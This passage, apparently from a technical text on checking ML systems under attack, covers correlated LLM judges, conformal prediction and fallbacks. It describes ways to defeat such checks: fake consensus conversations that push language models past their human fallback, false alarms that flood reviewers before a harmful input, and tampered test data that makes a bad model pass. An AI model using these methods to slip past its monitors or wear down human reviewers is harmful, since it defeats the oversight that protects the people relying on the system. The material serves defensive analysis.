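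Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, so judges that make different mistakes also need to be accurate enough to be useful.

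A second check can even make an attack more successful. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied a language-model agent that schedules maintenance for simulated jet engines. A neural network predicts each engine's remaining life from sensor readings, and the agent chooses immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. An attacker who altered the readings to make engines seem close to failure caused harmful decisions in 54% of the cases where harm was possible.

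When the researchers added a validator that compared the agent's decision with a fixed rule, the attack's success rate rose to 88%. The rule used the same false prediction as the agent. In about a third of the attacked cases, the agent had cautiously chosen a harmless inspection. The validator rejected these choices because they didn't match the prediction, and sent the agent the decision to make instead.

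Another check compared each prediction with earlier ones for the same engine. An engine's remaining life can't increase, and it can fall by only one cycle for each cycle of use. On its own, this check reduced the attack's success rate to 8%. It worked better because the altered readings had not affected the predictions made before the attack.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about how often a model's answers include the right one. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of possible answers. The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, needs labelled examples that the engineers didn't use to train the model. For the wildlife camera, it could use 99 labelled pictures:

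1. Give each picture a score equal to one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the true animal.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new picture, return every animal with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the true animal if the new picture is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 pictures are equally likely. The new picture's true score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it no higher than the threshold. The argument works for any classifier, even a poor one, although a poor classifier will return larger sets.

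A trust rule could accept an answer when the set contains only one animal and ask a person otherwise. But the 90% guarantee applies to all pictures taken together, so it may not hold for the accepted ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pictures get a set with one animal, and 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the true animal. All 100 misses could be among those 600, so up to 17% of the accepted answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

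An attacker can break exchangeability by altering the new picture, because nobody altered the 99 calibration pictures in the same way. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a fox probabilities of 0.55 for fox and 0.35 for badger. The set contains both animals, so the picture goes to a person. An attacker then alters the picture so that the classifier gives 0.05 for fox and 0.90 for badger. The set now contains only badger, and the program accepts badger as the answer.

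Under attack, the chance that the prediction set contains the true answer equals the share of attacked inputs whose true answer still scores below the old threshold. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes that this share can fall towards zero if the attacker sufficiently lowers the probability the model assigns to the true answer.

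An attacker may be able to do this without changing the question. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four small language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%, but it didn't fall when the other models disagreed with one another or agreed on the right answer.

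The failure was larger on some questions than the average showed. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and looked at questions on which it was unsure but its sets still usually contained the right answer. On these questions, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall share was still 76%. An attacker who didn't know any answers could also target the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. This cut the share on those questions from 92% to 52% but lowered the overall share only from 90% to 86%, a drop that an operator might easily overlook. Combining the models didn't cancel the error, because all four had read the same false conversation.

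The attack could also make the system skip its fallback. When the combined system switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its set contained only the wrong answer in 12% of cases, and a rule that accepts single answers would have acted on it. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested. Raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% reduced the combined system's figure to 2%, but the sets grew and the system could act on far fewer questions by itself.

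Calibrating on attacked examples can restore the guarantee if the real attack is as strong as the one used in calibration. But Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, note that the operator usually doesn't know the real attack's strength and so can't guarantee exactly 90%. They instead aim for a range, such as 87% to 93%, over a limited range of attack strengths. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calculates how far the guarantee can fall when an attacker changes the input by a limited amount. There is no obvious limit on how much an invented conversation can change the input.

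### Choosing a fallback

The decision threshold above assumed that the fallback was worth nothing. If it has an average value *V*, acting is worthwhile when

$$q < \frac{B-V}{B+L}$$

Suppose the fallback is a person who always gets the answer right but whose time costs half the benefit, so *V* is 0.5*B*. With *L* still at 99*B*, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%. Even in the first situation, where 0.54% of passes are unreliable, sending everything to the person would be better.

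| Fallback | Cost when the alarm is false | What an attacker can gain by forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The benefit of acting | The service stops |
| A person | Time and delay | An overloaded person who checks less carefully |
| Another sensor | Often some accuracy | Reliance on a sensor that is easier to fool |
| A smaller or reversible action | Part of the benefit | Many small losses, or repeated work to undo them |

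Abstention is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A program can leave a wildlife picture unfiled for a week, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, abstaining often means using a default system or holding back an automated action. In research on *learning to defer*, a system instead learns which cases to hand to a person or another expert, usually taking the expert's accuracy into account.

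A person can notice things the program can't measure, but only with enough time and information. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers deploying AI agents in businesses, treats human review as part of the system under test and measures the combined reliability, workload and cost.

A second sensor helps if it doesn't share the first one's weakness, but an attacker may be able to choose when the system switches to it. For example, someone who has set up false Wi-Fi access points could jam satellite signals so that a phone relies on Wi-Fi to find its position.

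Smaller or reversible actions change the decision threshold by reducing the loss. For example, a bank could delay a payment so that it has time to cancel it. If this halves the benefit and cuts the loss from 99*B* to 4.5*B*, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. The bank could then act in the second situation, where 1.5% of passes are unreliable. It would also need to limit the total amount sent, because an attacker could repeat a small payment many times.

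### Forced false alarms

An attacker who can't make a wrong output pass may still be able to make correct outputs fail. Arunkumar and colleagues altered sensor readings to trigger their own monitor, so that it sent 96% of decisions to a person for review. They valued each review at $45, or half an hour of a maintenance planner's time, so the attack cost about $43 per decision and produced no useful maintenance. They didn't propose a complete defence, but they pointed out that the attack is easy to notice because the monitor normally sends only a few percent of decisions for review.

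Noticing the attack doesn't reduce the number of warnings a person has to check. In the first situation of the worked example, 735 inputs fail the indicator and 250 of them are unreliable, so about a third of the warnings are true. At two minutes each, a person can check them all in about 25 hours. If an attacker makes another 4,265 ordinary inputs fail, the person has 5,000 warnings to check, which takes about 167 hours, and only 5% of the warnings are true.

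A person who keeps finding nothing wrong has good reason to spend less time on each warning. Suppose the person caught 95% of the unreliable inputs before the attack but catches only half afterwards. The number missed rises from about 12 to 125. That is more than the 50 unreliable inputs that pass the indicator, even though the attacker hasn't made the indicator accept any more.

People may also turn off the warnings, as some pilots have done with terrain alerts. Arunkumar and colleagues write that operators switch off condition monitoring because of nuisance alarms, but they give this as an engineering observation and don't measure it.

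Overloading the fallback can also make it rational to accept riskier inputs. If delays and mistakes reduce the fallback's value to −*B*, the threshold in the worked example rises from 1% to 2%. The operator should then act on passes in the second situation, even though 1.5% of them are unreliable, because using the fallback would be worse. An attacker could therefore flood the fallback, then send a harmful input.

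Making the indicator stricter adds review work and may not help much. In the jet-engine tests, Arunkumar and colleagues raised the monitor's target false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, which increased the added review cost from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision. An attacker who persistently altered the readings could still cause needless maintenance decisions for 78% of the readings from healthy engines, down from 87%.

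### Testing a complete rule

Engineers should set the threshold on data they didn't use to build the indicator, then measure the result on a third set. Borji fitted a Mahalanobis check to one group of clean pictures and used another group to set its false-alarm rate at 5%. Setting the threshold on the first group would have made false alarms look rarer than they were, because the check was fitted to those pictures.

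The examples also have to be independent enough to count separately. In the jet-engine data, each example covered 30 cycles of use and shared 29 of them with the next. When the researchers treated these examples as exchangeable and aimed for 5% false alarms, one version of their monitor rejected 14% of the clean examples. The monitor compares new predictions with ones it has accepted, so one false alarm could leave it with outdated values and cause more false alarms. Setting the threshold on whole engines instead lowered the rate to 3.4%.

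Someone can also make a bad model pass its test by tampering with the test data. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures with random labels, so it was right only 9.8% of the time, about as good as guessing among ten classes. They then changed each test picture to lead the classifier to the correct answer, and its accuracy rose to 100%. The changes were too small for people to notice, and the test labels were still correct.

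Adversarial training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A classifier trained this way was right on 97% of altered pictures, compared with 84% of unaltered ones. An operator can make this attack harder by collecting the test data independently and keeping it away from anyone who wants the model to pass.

Testers also need to attack the whole rule, including the final action and the fallback. The next table shows how often an attack on the sensor readings could make the maintenance system order work on a healthy engine. The fixed attack was the same for every defence, while the adaptive attack was tailored to each one. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 70% of the time.

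| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4% | 49% |
| Width of the conformal interval | 24% | 93% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0% | 50% |
| Comparison with the engine's earlier predictions | 1% | 5% |

With only the fixed attack, the Mahalanobis check would have looked like the best choice. But even the adaptive test in the last row was too easy, because it let the attacker alter only one set of readings. When the attacker could shift the predictions gradually, each false value became part of the history for the next comparison, and the attack succeeded for 64% of the readings from healthy engines. A test should therefore last as long as a real attacker could keep attacking, and it should include attempts to flood the fallback.

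Finally, a test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion hours, the system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. Trials that aren't independent count for less. If all the examples from one engine tend to succeed or fail together, 10,000 examples from 100 engines may count as only about 100 trials, which raises the limit from 0.03% to 3%.

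The limit applies only to cases sampled the same way as the trials. If the wildlife program files 3,000 randomly chosen summer pictures without a mistake, its error rate on summer pictures is probably below 0.1%, but it may do much worse on pictures taken in snow. Likewise, 3,000 failed attacks don't show that an attacker has less than a 0.1% chance of success, because a real attacker can try a method the testers didn't use.
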